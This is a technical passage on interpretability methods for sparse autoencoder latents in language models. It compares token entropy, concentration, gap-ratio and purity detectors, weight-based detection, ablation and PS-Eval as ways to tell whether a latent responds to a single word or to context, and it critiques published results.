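Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of positions used to compute it. With 20 positions, the maximum is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, even for a latent that fires equally on every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. This explains why D falls from 5.64 to 4.13 in the last column. Real examples can contain several active tokens, which raises the maximum somewhat.

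Latents with the same number of examples have the same maximum entropy. If we count all active positions, the maximum differs between latents, because some fire much more often than others. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a latent active at 0.18% of positions has about 18 active positions and a maximum entropy of 4.2 bits, while one active at 0.44% has 44 and a maximum of 5.5 bits. With a larger corpus, this difference matters little for most latents. For rare ones, it helps to draw the same number of active positions from each latent before comparing them.

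Word frequency sets a second limit. D reaches the maximum only because every type in the invented corpus is equally common. In real text, a latent that ignores the current token will fire mostly on common words because most positions contain them. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the most frequent 1% of tokens account for 80% of occurrences. If that proportion held for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the entropy of the text itself could be at most 11.0 bits, compared with 15.6 bits if all tokens were equally frequent. The right comparison for a latent's entropy is therefore the entropy of a random sample of positions from the same corpus, not the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

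Entropy can also be low for a latent that fires on two words, if one is much more common than the other. Suppose a latent has the value 1 on every "the" and every "dialysis" and 0 on everything else, in a corpus with 50,000 occurrences of "the" and 50 of "dialysis". "The" then accounts for 99.9% of the summed activation and the entropy is about 0.01 bits, almost the same as for a latent that fires on one word. Dividing each type's summed activation by its number of occurrences before computing the shares would give the two words equal weight and an entropy of 1 bit. But a single chance activation on a rare token could then change the entropy a lot, so this version needs a minimum count per token.

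### Units and normalisation

Gerasimov and colleagues use the natural logarithm, so their entropies are in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so D's 5.64 bits are 3.91 nats. Other papers divide the entropy by a maximum to get a value between 0 and 1. Heap and colleagues print values below 1 for every individual latent, even those that fire on many unrelated words, which suggests that they do this too.

The normalized entropy depends on which maximum is used. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size keeps the order of the latents and gives 0.59 for C and 1.00 for D. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of types on which the latent fires gives 1.00 for both, because each spreads its activity evenly over its own set of words. For A, this second ratio is 0/0 and therefore undefined. It measures evenness but not how many words a latent responds to.

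### Tokens or words

A latent that fires equally on the four forms of "bank", with and without a leading space or a capital letter, has an entropy of 2 bits if each token ID counts as its own type, and 0 bits if all four count as one word. When Cho and colleagues look for single-token latents, they treat a vocabulary item and its morphological variants as one. Merging can also join forms with different meanings. For example, ignoring capitals turns "US" and "us" into the same word.

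Merging spellings doesn't help when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. Heap and colleagues' study prints five examples for one latent from the 28th layer of a large model, and all five mention the company Procter & Gamble. The latent's entropy is 0.423, slightly higher than the 0.414 of a latent for numbers in formal documents, probably because the company's name takes up several tokens and the latent fires on more than one of them.

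Entropy over broader groups of tokens measures how many kinds of token a latent fires on. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied models that read medical records as sequences of coded events. At the input layer, 45.7% of latents fired on only one token type. By layer 6, the average latent fired on 29.9 types, but the entropy over clinical categories had risen only from 0.06 to 0.43 nats. The effective number of categories was about 1.5, so most latents had spread to many tokens within one category. Computing the entropy over both tokens and groups distinguishes a latent like C, which fires on ten words of one kind, from a latent that fires on ten unrelated words.

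### Token concentration

Token concentration, a measure closely related to token entropy, is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on a fixed number of its strongest token types. Ma and colleagues use the top 30 types, ranked by the latent's mean activation on each, and consider only types that occur at least five times. They call a latent highly token-dependent when the share exceeds 0.5. Between 30% and 78% of their candidate reasoning latents met this criterion, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

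Concentration is easier to explain than entropy, but it depends on how the fixed number of types compares with the size of the vocabulary. In the invented corpus, 30 types are more than half of the vocabulary, so D would have a concentration of 0.60 and pass the threshold, although it doesn't depend on the current token at all. With the top three types instead, A scores 1.00, E 0.68, C 0.30 and D 0.06. This ranking is sensible, though C now looks fairly contextual because it responds to more than three words. Concentration also can't distinguish latents that respond to fewer words than the fixed number, so A, B and C would all score 1.00 with 30 types.

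Ranking by mean activation can also leave out the word that accounts for most of a latent's activation. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts of up to 64 tokens from each dataset, which gives at most 64,000 positions. Suppose that in a sample of this size a latent has the value 1 on all 3,200 occurrences of "the" and the value 2 on thirty rare names that occur five times each. The names fill the top 30 places because the latent's mean activation is higher on them, but they account for only 300 of its 3,500 units of activation. The concentration is therefore 0.09, which would suggest that the latent depends little on particular words, even though 31 words account for all of its activation. Ranking types by their total activation avoids this problem.

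### Trained and random models

Heap and colleagues used token entropy to look for a difference that other measures had missed. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several versions that had learned little or nothing. One was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced the embedding with a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent vector for a latent to detect.

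They then scored 100 latents from each SAE by automated interpretation. In their version, a language model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from a description of the latent, whether the latent activated on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would get, and 1 means no errors.

Scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained model, especially at larger sizes, while the control stayed near chance. An SAE can therefore get good interpretation scores on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest this may happen because random layers largely preserve the sparse structure already in the tokens, or because they add to it.

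Token entropy was generally lower for the random models than for the trained models, so the random models' latents fired on one or a few tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. The control had high entropy throughout, as expected when tokens have no fixed vectors.

Individual latents show why the interpretation score does not capture this. One latent in the trained model's first layer has an entropy of 0.009, and its five printed examples all contain a name beginning with "Kre", such as Kreber or Kreiger. The automatic description instead mentions words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or return. The latent still scores 0.961, because spotting a fixed string of letters doesn't require understanding what the latent means. In the random models, latents with low entropy tended to have better scores. This relation was weaker in the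 trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and a good score. One of them, for the beginnings of surnames, has an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900.

Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and warn that token entropy does not measure abstractness directly. Their control supports the warning. The printed control latents have entropies of about 0.56 to 0.61, almost as high as the surname latent's, but their descriptions predict their activations no better than guessing. High entropy therefore rules out a latent for a single token, but does not show whether the latent represents a concept or nothing in particular. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) instead computes an entropy over the input positions that influence a latent, not over token types.

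Entropy may not rise steadily with depth in every model. Ma and colleagues computed concentration and normalised entropy for all layers of Gemma-3-4B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Entropy was highest and concentration lowest in the middle layers, which suggests that latents in earlier and later layers depended more on the current token. This agrees with Rizwan and colleagues' finding that probes identified the current token least well in the middle of the network. The two entropy studies used different models, texts and positions, so the cause of their disagreement is unclear.

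### Latents that reappear and latents that don't

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn partly different latents. To find out what kind of latent fails to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and the same training data in the same order. They counted a latent as present in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer.

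Unstable latents had lower entropy on average, meaning they fired on a narrower range of tokens, but the entropies of both stable and unstable latents formed two main clusters, one low and one high. The two groups differed in what they responded to. Stable latents ranged from single words and tight groups of synonyms to broader concepts that many words can express, and unstable ones from punctuation and formatting to short fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

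A latent can have high entropy and still respond only to spelling. A latent for the letters "ing" would fire on hundreds of token types, and its entropy could match that of a latent for legal language, because entropy doesn't measure what the tokens have in common. Similarly, a latent for a common word and a latent for a full stop can have the same low entropy. Reading the list of tokens each latent fires on resolves most such cases.

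Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Almost none of the latents were stable, although many still had good automatic descriptions. Together with the low entropies in the random Pythia models, this suggests that SAEs easily learn latents for particular tokens from an untrained network, but that different SAEs learn different ones.

### Categories with few words

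Entropy also depends on how many different words in the corpus fit the latent. A latent for a grammatical category can only fire on members of that category that occur in the text, and if only one occurs, the latent looks like a latent for that word.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, encountered this problem with determiners, such as "the" and "a". They studied an SAE on layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, using English sentences with every word labeled by part of speech. For each part of speech, they trained a classifier on the latents' activations, ranked the latents by their weight in it, and counted how many top-ranked latents they needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the category's words. Prepositions needed 16 latents, nouns 34 and proper nouns 60.

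Bondielli and colleagues interpret the differences between categories mainly as differences in how much the words vary. A category with a handful of fixed forms needs only a handful of latents, one for each form, so they argue against concluding that the model represents prepositions more abstractly than nouns. Short test sentences such as "I see the dog" supported their view. When the determiner was always "the", activity among the determiner latents took a single value. It varied only in sentences that alternated between "a" or "an" and a plural noun with no determiner.

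Word identity only partly explained the results. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.54 when the classifier had to predict a part of speech assigned to each word at random, which it could learn only by memorising words. But these results are for groups of latents, and don't show whether any single latent responds to determiners as a category.

Suppose a latent fires on every determiner, and 60% of the determiners in the corpus are "the", 30% are "a" and 10% are "an". Its token entropy is 1.30 bits, while a latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0. In a corpus where every determiner is "the", both latents have an entropy of 0 and fire at the same positions, so no score based on that corpus could separate them. Even in varied text, a perfect determiner latent will have a much lower entropy than a perfect noun latent, because English has few determiners and thousands of nouns.

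The latent's entropy can be compared with the entropy of the category's own words in the same corpus. In this example, a suspected determiner latent should come close to 1.30 bits, and a much lower value would suggest a latent for one of the words. If the category's entropy is near zero, the corpus has too little variety for the test, which then requires text with other words from the category.

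## Detecting latents that respond to a single word

Variance explained and token entropy both place a latent on a scale, so counting the latents that respond to a single word also requires a cutoff. Cho and colleagues used a yes-or-no rule to find single-token latents, whose activation comes mostly from one vocabulary item and its variants. They applied the rule to 3.9 million latents from public dictionaries for six models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B (9 billion).

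### Gap ratio, purity and complete words

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, lists the tokens on which each latent is most active. Cho and colleagues took the 20 strongest entries for each latent and computed two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \qquad\qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{\#\{i : t_i = t\}}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two largest activations in the list, and $t_i$ is the token in entry $i$. The gap ratio is large when the strongest activation is well above the next one. Lexical purity is the share of entries taken up by the most common word. It ignores capitalization and leading spaces, and the code for this detector also merges inflected forms that share a stem.

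A latent counts as single-token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a complete word. A token counts as a complete word if it carries the tokenizer's mark for the start of a word, usually a leading space. This definition excludes endings such as "ing" but includes the first piece of a split word, such as "Kre" in "Kreber".

Suppose a latent's list has " triangle" in nine entries, " Triangle" in three, " triangles" in four and " pyramid" in four, and its two largest activations are 10.0 and 6.5. The gap ratio is 3.5/10, or 0.35, which passes. With exact token types, purity is 9/20, or 0.45, which fails. Ignoring capitalization raises purity to 0.60, which just passes, and also merging the plural raises it to 0.80. The latent passes the complete-word rule if its strongest activation is on " triangle", but fails it if that activation is on "triangle"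 without the leading space, as might happen after an opening bracket.

Merging by stem can join unrelated words, as ignoring capitals can. Cho and colleagues show a latent for "Parks" whose strongest tokens include "Park", "parking" and "Recreation". The latent's purity is 0.64, which is not a multiple of 1/20, so the calculation must differ from the published formula.

A bigger problem with the gap ratio is that the two largest activations can belong to the same word. This must happen often in the real lists. A single-token latent's tenth-strongest activation averages about 0.3 times its strongest, so a token that appeared only once in the top ten could hold at most about 27% of the total activation in the list. The top token holds 92%, so it must fill several entries.

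A latent that responds equally strongly to every occurrence of its word therefore has a gap ratio of 0. In the invented corpus, the 20 strongest activations of latent A are all on "bank" and all equal to 1. Its purity is 1.00 but its gap ratio is 0, so the standard example of a lexical latent fails the test. Latent E fails for the same reason. Comparing the strongest activation with the strongest one on a different word would avoid this problem, giving 1.00 for A, 0.90 for E and 0 for C and D.

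Like token entropy, purity cannot distinguish B from A, since in a larger corpus B would fill its list with financial uses of "bank".

### How the criteria set the count

The number of single-token latents in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the thresholds. The table gives their share at five settings, first among one layer's 24,576 latents and then among all 294,912 latents in the 12 layers. The last column gives the share of selected latents whose automatic description contains their top token.

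| Gap | Purity | Complete word required | Latents | Share of one layer's width | Share of all latents | Description contains token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | no | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.36% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.43% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.43% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% | 81% |

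The complete-word rule has the largest effect, removing 91% of the 4,227 latents that pass the other two tests. Descriptions of the removed latents name the top token about as often as descriptions of the kept ones, so the removed latents seem just as closely tied to a token. The rule makes sense for counting whole-word latents, but a latent for a word ending also depends on the current token.

Cho and colleagues report the 364 latents as 1.48%, but they divided a count from all 12 layers by the number of latents in a single layer. The correct share across all layers is 0.12%. The first layer contains 331 of the 364, which is 1.35% of its latents, and the other eleven layers contain 33 in total. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate for the same GPT-2 dictionaries is far higher.

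The count of single-token latents also depends on the data export. In a newer export from Neuronpedia, it fell from 219 to 164 as the list grew from five entries to ten. The count of 364 comes from an older export with 20 entries, so it can't be compared with the newer counts.

### Is the gap threshold conservative?

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative and support this with a null model of the gap ratios that random activations would produce. They drew the shares of 20 tokens from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to split a total at random, and found a 99th-percentile gap ratio of 0.77. They argue that the gap-ratio threshold of 0.3 is conservative because it is well below 0.77. But random profiles should rarely pass a conservative threshold, so it should be near or above the 99th percentile.

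We can estimate how many random profiles would pass. If every way of splitting the total is equally likely, the shares behave like 20 independent exponential variables divided by their sum, and

$$P(\text{gap} > g) = \prod_{j=2}^{20} \frac{j}{j+c}, \qquad c = \frac{g}{1-g}.$$

For $g = 0.3$ this is 0.35, so about a third of random profiles pass. The 99th percentile in this version is about 0.68, so profiles from the published null model are probably more uneven and pass even more often.

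The full rule is much stricter than the gap threshold alone, because a random list would rarely have the same word in 12 of 20 entries. Raising the gap threshold to 0.77 would not be a good solution either, because no latent in GemmaScope, Google's dictionaries for its Gemma models, would pass. The highest gap ratio Cho and colleagues report for them is 0.76.

### Detection from weights alone

The activation-based rule finds almost no single-token latents in the LlamaScope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Scope*). The reported prevalence is 46 times lower than in the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B. The gap threshold alone could explain this, since LlamaScope gap ratios reach only 0.17.

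Cho and colleagues attribute the low count to the conversion of the LlamaScope dictionaries from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which they say changes the distribution of activations. However, He and colleagues describe a conversion that leaves activations above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) lists thresholds of about 0.33 and 0.36 for two dictionaries on layer 15. The gap ratio uses only a latent's two largest activations, which are the least likely to fall below such a threshold. The conversion also rescales each latent, but this multiplies both activations by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Alternatively, many LlamaScope latents may, like latent A, respond about equally strongly to every occurrence of their word.

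To compare the dictionaries, Cho and colleagues built a second detector that needs no text:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Take the token with the highest similarity as the latent's target, and compute the gap ratio from the two highest similarities.
3. Select the latent if its gap ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest similarity exceeds 0.2, unless the target is whitespace or a special token.

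This detector finds 2,872 latents in the LlamaScope dictionaries, or 0.27% of the total. For Gemma-2-9B it finds 3,759, or 0.55%, so the 46-fold difference shrinks to a factor of two. All 2,872 latents were active on their target token at least once in 4,096 sequences of text. This is a weak test, because a latent could pass it while staying inactive on most occurrences of the word and firing on many other words.

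The detector can never select more than about 1% of a layer, so these percentages do not estimate how common single-token latents are. If a tenth of a layer's latents responded to single words, the detector would still miss at least nine out of ten of them. In a comparison of eight dictionaries of equal width, trained with different methods on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the detector selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the latents in six. The limit explains much of this agreement, because the detector would produce similar numbers for any dictionary with enough candidates. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the prevalence of single-token latents hardly depends on the activation function.

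Mixing the two detectors can also create apparent trends. Cho and colleagues report that the share of single-token latents in the first layer falls from 1.35% in GPT-2 Small to 0.50% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% in Gemma-2-9B. The 1.35% comes from activations, while the 0.50% matches the 82 latents that the weight-based detector found in Gemma-2-2B. The weight-based detector found 76 in the first layer of Gemma-2-9B, or 0.46%, so the two Gemma models hardly differ by that measure.

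### Which weights to use

The second detector uses only the decoder, but the encoder determines when a latent fires. This is a particular problem in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, which use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. If a latent's decoder direction is close to the embedding of "hair", the latent might fire on "hair", or it might fire on other words and make "hair" more likely to come next.

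Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that some latents in Gemma-2 models respond to a particular word, while others predict it as the next token. For each latent, they listed the 20 next tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear in this list, and its output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes the listed tokens. One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of "primary" and an output score near zero. Another, in layer 22, had an output score of 0.81 for forms of "hair" but an input score of 0, so none of its strongest activations were on those words. Few latents scored highly on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and close to zero in the last third, so many of the latents that a decoder-based detector selects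 in late layers may predict their target word without responding to it.

Using the encoder avoids part of this problem. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took the dot product of each latent's encoder direction with every token embedding. A latent passed their test if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. This test favours latents whose top tokens include many forms of one word. The gap ratio disfavours them, because "triangle" and "triangles" probably have similar embeddings, which would bring the two highest similarities close together.

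In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output matrices, many latents in the early layers passed the encoder test, but almost none did after the first third of the network. When Liu and Deng paired the decoder with the output matrix instead, the pass rate rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Moving from the loosest to the strictest cutoffs lowered the average pass rate for Llama's encoder test from 12.5% to 3.2%, but the pattern across layers stayed broadly similar.

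Later latents may still depend on the current token despite the decline with depth. The test compares the encoder with the original embeddings, but a model may encode the token differently in later layers, as BERT does. A late latent could respond to a word through this new encoding and still fail the test.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) deals with this by also following connections through earlier layers. It studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its method, WeightLens, first looks for tokens whose embeddings have an unusually large dot product with a latent's encoder direction, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It adds the tokens already found for earlier latents that connect strongly to this one. It then runs the model on these candidates, keeps only those that activate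 the latent, and merges inflected forms.

WeightLens found at least one such token for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are much higher than those for single-token latents, partly because the criterion is looser. WeightLens tests whether some token is sufficient to activate the latent, while purity is closer to a test of whether only one token activates it. A latent that responds to ten number words could therefore pass the WeightLens test, as could one that also fires in many other situations.

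### Evidence that the selected latents respond to words

Cho and colleagues checked their activation-based selection in three main ways. First, they compared it with the latents' automatic descriptions, which contained the top token for 64% of single-token latents and 8% of the others. They treat this evidence as independent of the activations, but such descriptions are usually written from the latent's most strongly activating texts, and one of Neuronpedia's methods also shows the describing model the top token. The match therefore confirms that a reader of the same evidence would name the same word.

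The second check used only decoder directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity between two single-token latents was 0.103, which is 4.7 times the 0.022 for other latents, although even 0.103 means that the directions are almost at right angles. The rule did not use decoder weights to select latents, so this is better evidence that it finds a distinct group. The similarity does not show that each latent in the group responds to only one word, since latents for small sets of words might cluster in the same way.

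The third check was the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector to find the next token it promotes most. For 89% of single-token latents, the decoder direction most promoted the same token that most activated the latent, compared with 12% of other latents. The decoder directions of single-token latents were also closer to that token's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other latents. In GPT-2, these two results largely measure the same thing because the input and output matrices are identical.

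### What ablation adds

None of these checks tests whether the model uses the latents, so Cho and colleagues took latents from the weight-based detector and removed them one at a time. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the target token's logit, the score that determines how likely the token is to come next. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen latents of similar activation strength.

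Removing a single-token latent lowered the target's logit significantly more than removing a comparison latent in 178 of 208 layer conditions. The conditions covered every available layer in seven combinations of model and dictionary. Results were weakest for Gemma-3-1B, where the difference was significant in 27 of 51 conditions.

Most of the effects were small. In six of the seven combinations, the median drop was between 0.002 and 0.027. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.002 reduces a token's odds by about 0.2%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the median drop was 0.37, which reduces the odds by about 31%. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 13 to 30 times larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first, as one would expect if more of the later latents predict their target word.

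Part of the effect could also come from how the latents were selected, since subtracting any vector close to a token's embedding might lower that token's logit. Cho and colleagues therefore compared single-token latents with the other latents whose decoder directions were closest to the target token's embedding. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average drop from the comparison latents was 69% as large, even though their directions were much less similar to the embedding.

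Ablation measures a latent's effect on the output, so it cannot show which words activate the latent. The "hair" latent would probably have a large effect on the logit for "hair", although it activates most strongly on other words. The "primary" latent might have almost no effect on the logit for "primary", because detecting a word is no reason to expect the same word next. When Arad and colleagues amplified that latent strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Liu and Deng therefore use ablation only to test claims about the decoder. Finding out what activates a latent requires comparing its activations on different inputs.

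## Comparing a latent's activation on the same token across contexts

One can test whether context affects a latent by keeping the current token fixed and changing the text before it. The report should give how often the latent fires on that token and how much its activation varies.

### The same-token firing rate

For latent $j$ and token type $t$, the same-token firing rate is the share of the type's occurrences on which the latent is active:

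$$r_j(t) = \frac{\#\{i : t_i = t,\ z_i > 0\}}{n_t}$$

The obvious token to test is the latent's top token, the type on which its mean activation is highest. The spread is the standard deviation of the latent's activation over that token's occurrences, including those where the activation is zero. Its square is the within-token variance for that type.

| Latent | Share of all positions where it fires | Firing rate on top token | Firing rate on its other tokens | Mean and spread on top token |
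|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every "bank" | 2% | 100% | – | 1.0, 0 |
| B: financial "bank" | 1% | 50% | – | 0.5, 0.5 |
| C: ten number words | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1.0, 0 |
| D: medical text | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1, 0.3 |
| E: strong on "bank", weak in medical text | 11.8% | 100% | 10% | 10.0, 0 |

The firing rate separates A from B, which token entropy could not. It is most informative when compared with how often the latent fires overall. For example, D fires on 10% of the occurrences of its top token, but it also fires on 10% of all positions, so that token doesn't make D more likely to fire.

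If a latent has only one strength when it is on, the spread is determined by the firing rate $q$ as $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and adds no information. The spread is useful for latents that always fire but at varying strength. For example, the latent that activates at 2 on river banks and 3 on financial ones has a firing rate of 100%, so only the spread shows the effect of context.

Testing only the top token makes E look as lexical as A. On each of the other 49 types, E fires on 2 of 20 occurrences, or 10%, as D does. Averaging over types doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the types are weighted. E's average firing rate is 11.8% with equal weights, 25% when types are weighted by their number of active positions, and 70% when they are weighted by total activation. It is better to list separate rates for several of the strongest types and a few types drawn from the latent's weaker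 activations.

### Choosing the occurrences

Occurrences of a token in ordinary text show how a latent behaves in typical contexts, but one kind of context may dominate the sample. In a collection of financial news, nearly every "bank" is a lender, so B's firing rate on the token would approach 100%. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of context avoids this problem, because B fires on 100% of financial uses of "bank" and 0% of the others, regardless of how common each is.

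Choosing the top token and measuring its firing rate on the same text inflates the rate. Suppose D's 100 active positions fell at random instead of exactly twice on each type. There would then be an almost 90% chance that at least one of the 50 types had a firing rate of 25% or more, and that type would probably become the top token. Choosing the token on one half of the corpus and measuring its rate on the other half removes this bias.

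If a latent fires on half of 20 occurrences of a token, its true firing rate on that token could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 100 occurrences, the range narrows to 40–60%. A latent that fires on all 20 occurrences could still have a true rate of 86%, and it would have to fire on about 300 occurrences in a row to put the rate above 99%. These figures assume that the occurrences are independent. Ten mentions of a bank in one article are closer to a single observation, so it makes sense to take one occurrence per document.

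Rare words may not occur often enough, and some contexts hardly occur at all. A language model can write the contexts instead. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this for thousands of latents, though without fixing the token. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and called the share that activated it the latent's sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with good automatic descriptions in a million-latent dictionary, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less. Human judges rated 79% of the written passages that failed to activate such latents as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate them. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents, not from badly written passages.

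Sensitivity and the same-token firing rate can differ widely. A language model given examples for D would write more medical text, so D's sensitivity would be near 100%, even though D fires on only 10% of the occurrences of any one word. Measuring the same-token rate requires instructing the model to use the same word in different subjects, senses and sentence positions.

The written contexts also need to differ from each other. Tian and colleagues measured the longest run of identical tokens that two passages shared, ending at the point of activation, since later tokens cannot affect the activation. Among pairs of written passages, 27.9% shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of natural examples. Requesting all ten passages at once gave more variety than making ten separate requests.

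### PS-Eval: does the strongest latent change with the sense?

The best-known test of this kind keeps the word the same and varies its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) introduces PS-Eval, which is built from an existing dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. PS-Eval contains 1,112 pairs in which the shared word is a single token for GPT-2. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half. For example, the "space" between someone's teeth has the same sense as an open "space" in the jungle, but a different sense from the "space" where astronauts walk.

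The test finds the latent with the highest activation on the shared word in each sentence. If both sentences have the same top latent, the test predicts that the senses match; otherwise, it predicts that they differ. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same top latent, and precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent whose senses match. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different top latents.

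Always answering "same" gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The table compares these scores with those of 24,576-latent dictionaries on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. The precisions for ReLU and TopK 192 are calculated from the published F1 and recall.

| Dictionary | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.659 | 0.903 |
| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.995 |
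| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.496 | 0.980 |
| TopK, 384 active latents | 0.655 | 0.694 | 0.620 |
| TopK, 96 active latents | 0.649 | 0.525 | 0.881 |
| TopK, 192 active latents | 0.617 | 0.522 | 0.754 |
| Always answering "same" | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Only the ReLU dictionary beats the constant answer, also at layer 6, where it reaches 0.751 and the others reach between 0.599 and 0.632. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that newer activation functions don't necessarily separate meanings better, even though they are meant to improve the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. However, these dictionaries have unusually many active latents per token, with 531 for ReLU and more than 700 for the JumpReLU ones, for a vector of only 768 numbers. The dictionaries were also trained on the sentence dataset that supplied the test pairs, so the ranking may not hold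 for sparser dictionaries trained on general text.

Accuracy generally rose with dictionary size. At layer 4, it rose from 60.1% with 8 latents per dimension of the vector to 66.7% with 64, then fell to 65.8% with 128. At layer 6, it rose from 49.8% to 66.9% and was still rising at the largest size, so the evidence for a best size is weak.

In public dictionaries, a token's sense rarely determines its top latent. In a GPT-2 Small dictionary, the top latent was the same in 94% of same-sense pairs and 62% of different-sense pairs. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, it was the same in 74% and 70%, so a change of sense made almost no difference. Using a shared top latent to predict that two senses match gave an F1 of 0.60 for that dictionary, which is lower than the F1 from always answering "same sense".

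Specificity improved from about layer 6 of GPT-2 onwards and was higher for attention outputs than for MLP outputs or the residual stream. This fits the idea that attention brings in the context that determines a word's meaning. But specificity also rises when the top latent changes for reasons unrelated to meaning. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE with random activations would have a specificity of almost 1. The attention dictionary had a lower F1 than the other two, so at least part of its high specificity may come from such changes.

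PS-Eval scores a dictionary, and its results don't apply to single latents. Suppose one latent fires at strength 10 on every "bank", while two others fire at strength 1, one on financial banks and the other on riverside banks. The dictionary separates the senses perfectly, but PS-Eval finds the same top latent every time. A latent can also stop being the top one without changing at all, because another latent became stronger. The JumpReLU result in the table, with almost perfect recall and a precision of 0.5, could come from strong lexical latents or from one latent that is strongest on every word. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Their examples are mixed. The top latent for the astronauts' "space" promotes "flight" and "gravity" as next tokens, and the one for the gap between teeth promotes "Layout" and "vacated", but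 both also promote "shuttle".

The sentence pairs are still useful for testing one latent, by comparing how often it fires in exactly one of the two sentences for different-sense pairs and for same-sense pairs. The sentences in same-sense pairs also differ in wording, so these pairs show how much the latent changes for reasons other than sense.

### Self-similarity of whole vectors

The equivalent measure for the model's own activation vectors is older. Ethayarajh defined a word's self-similarity as the average cosine similarity between its vectors in $n$ different contexts:

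$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k)$$

If context has no effect, a word's vectors are all identical and its self-similarity is 1. As with maximum explainable variance, Ethayarajh subtracted the value for randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, that value is roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. An unadjusted self-similarity of 0.95 could therefore mean that a word's vectors hardly vary or that they vary as much as those of unrelated words, depending on the layer. The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer.

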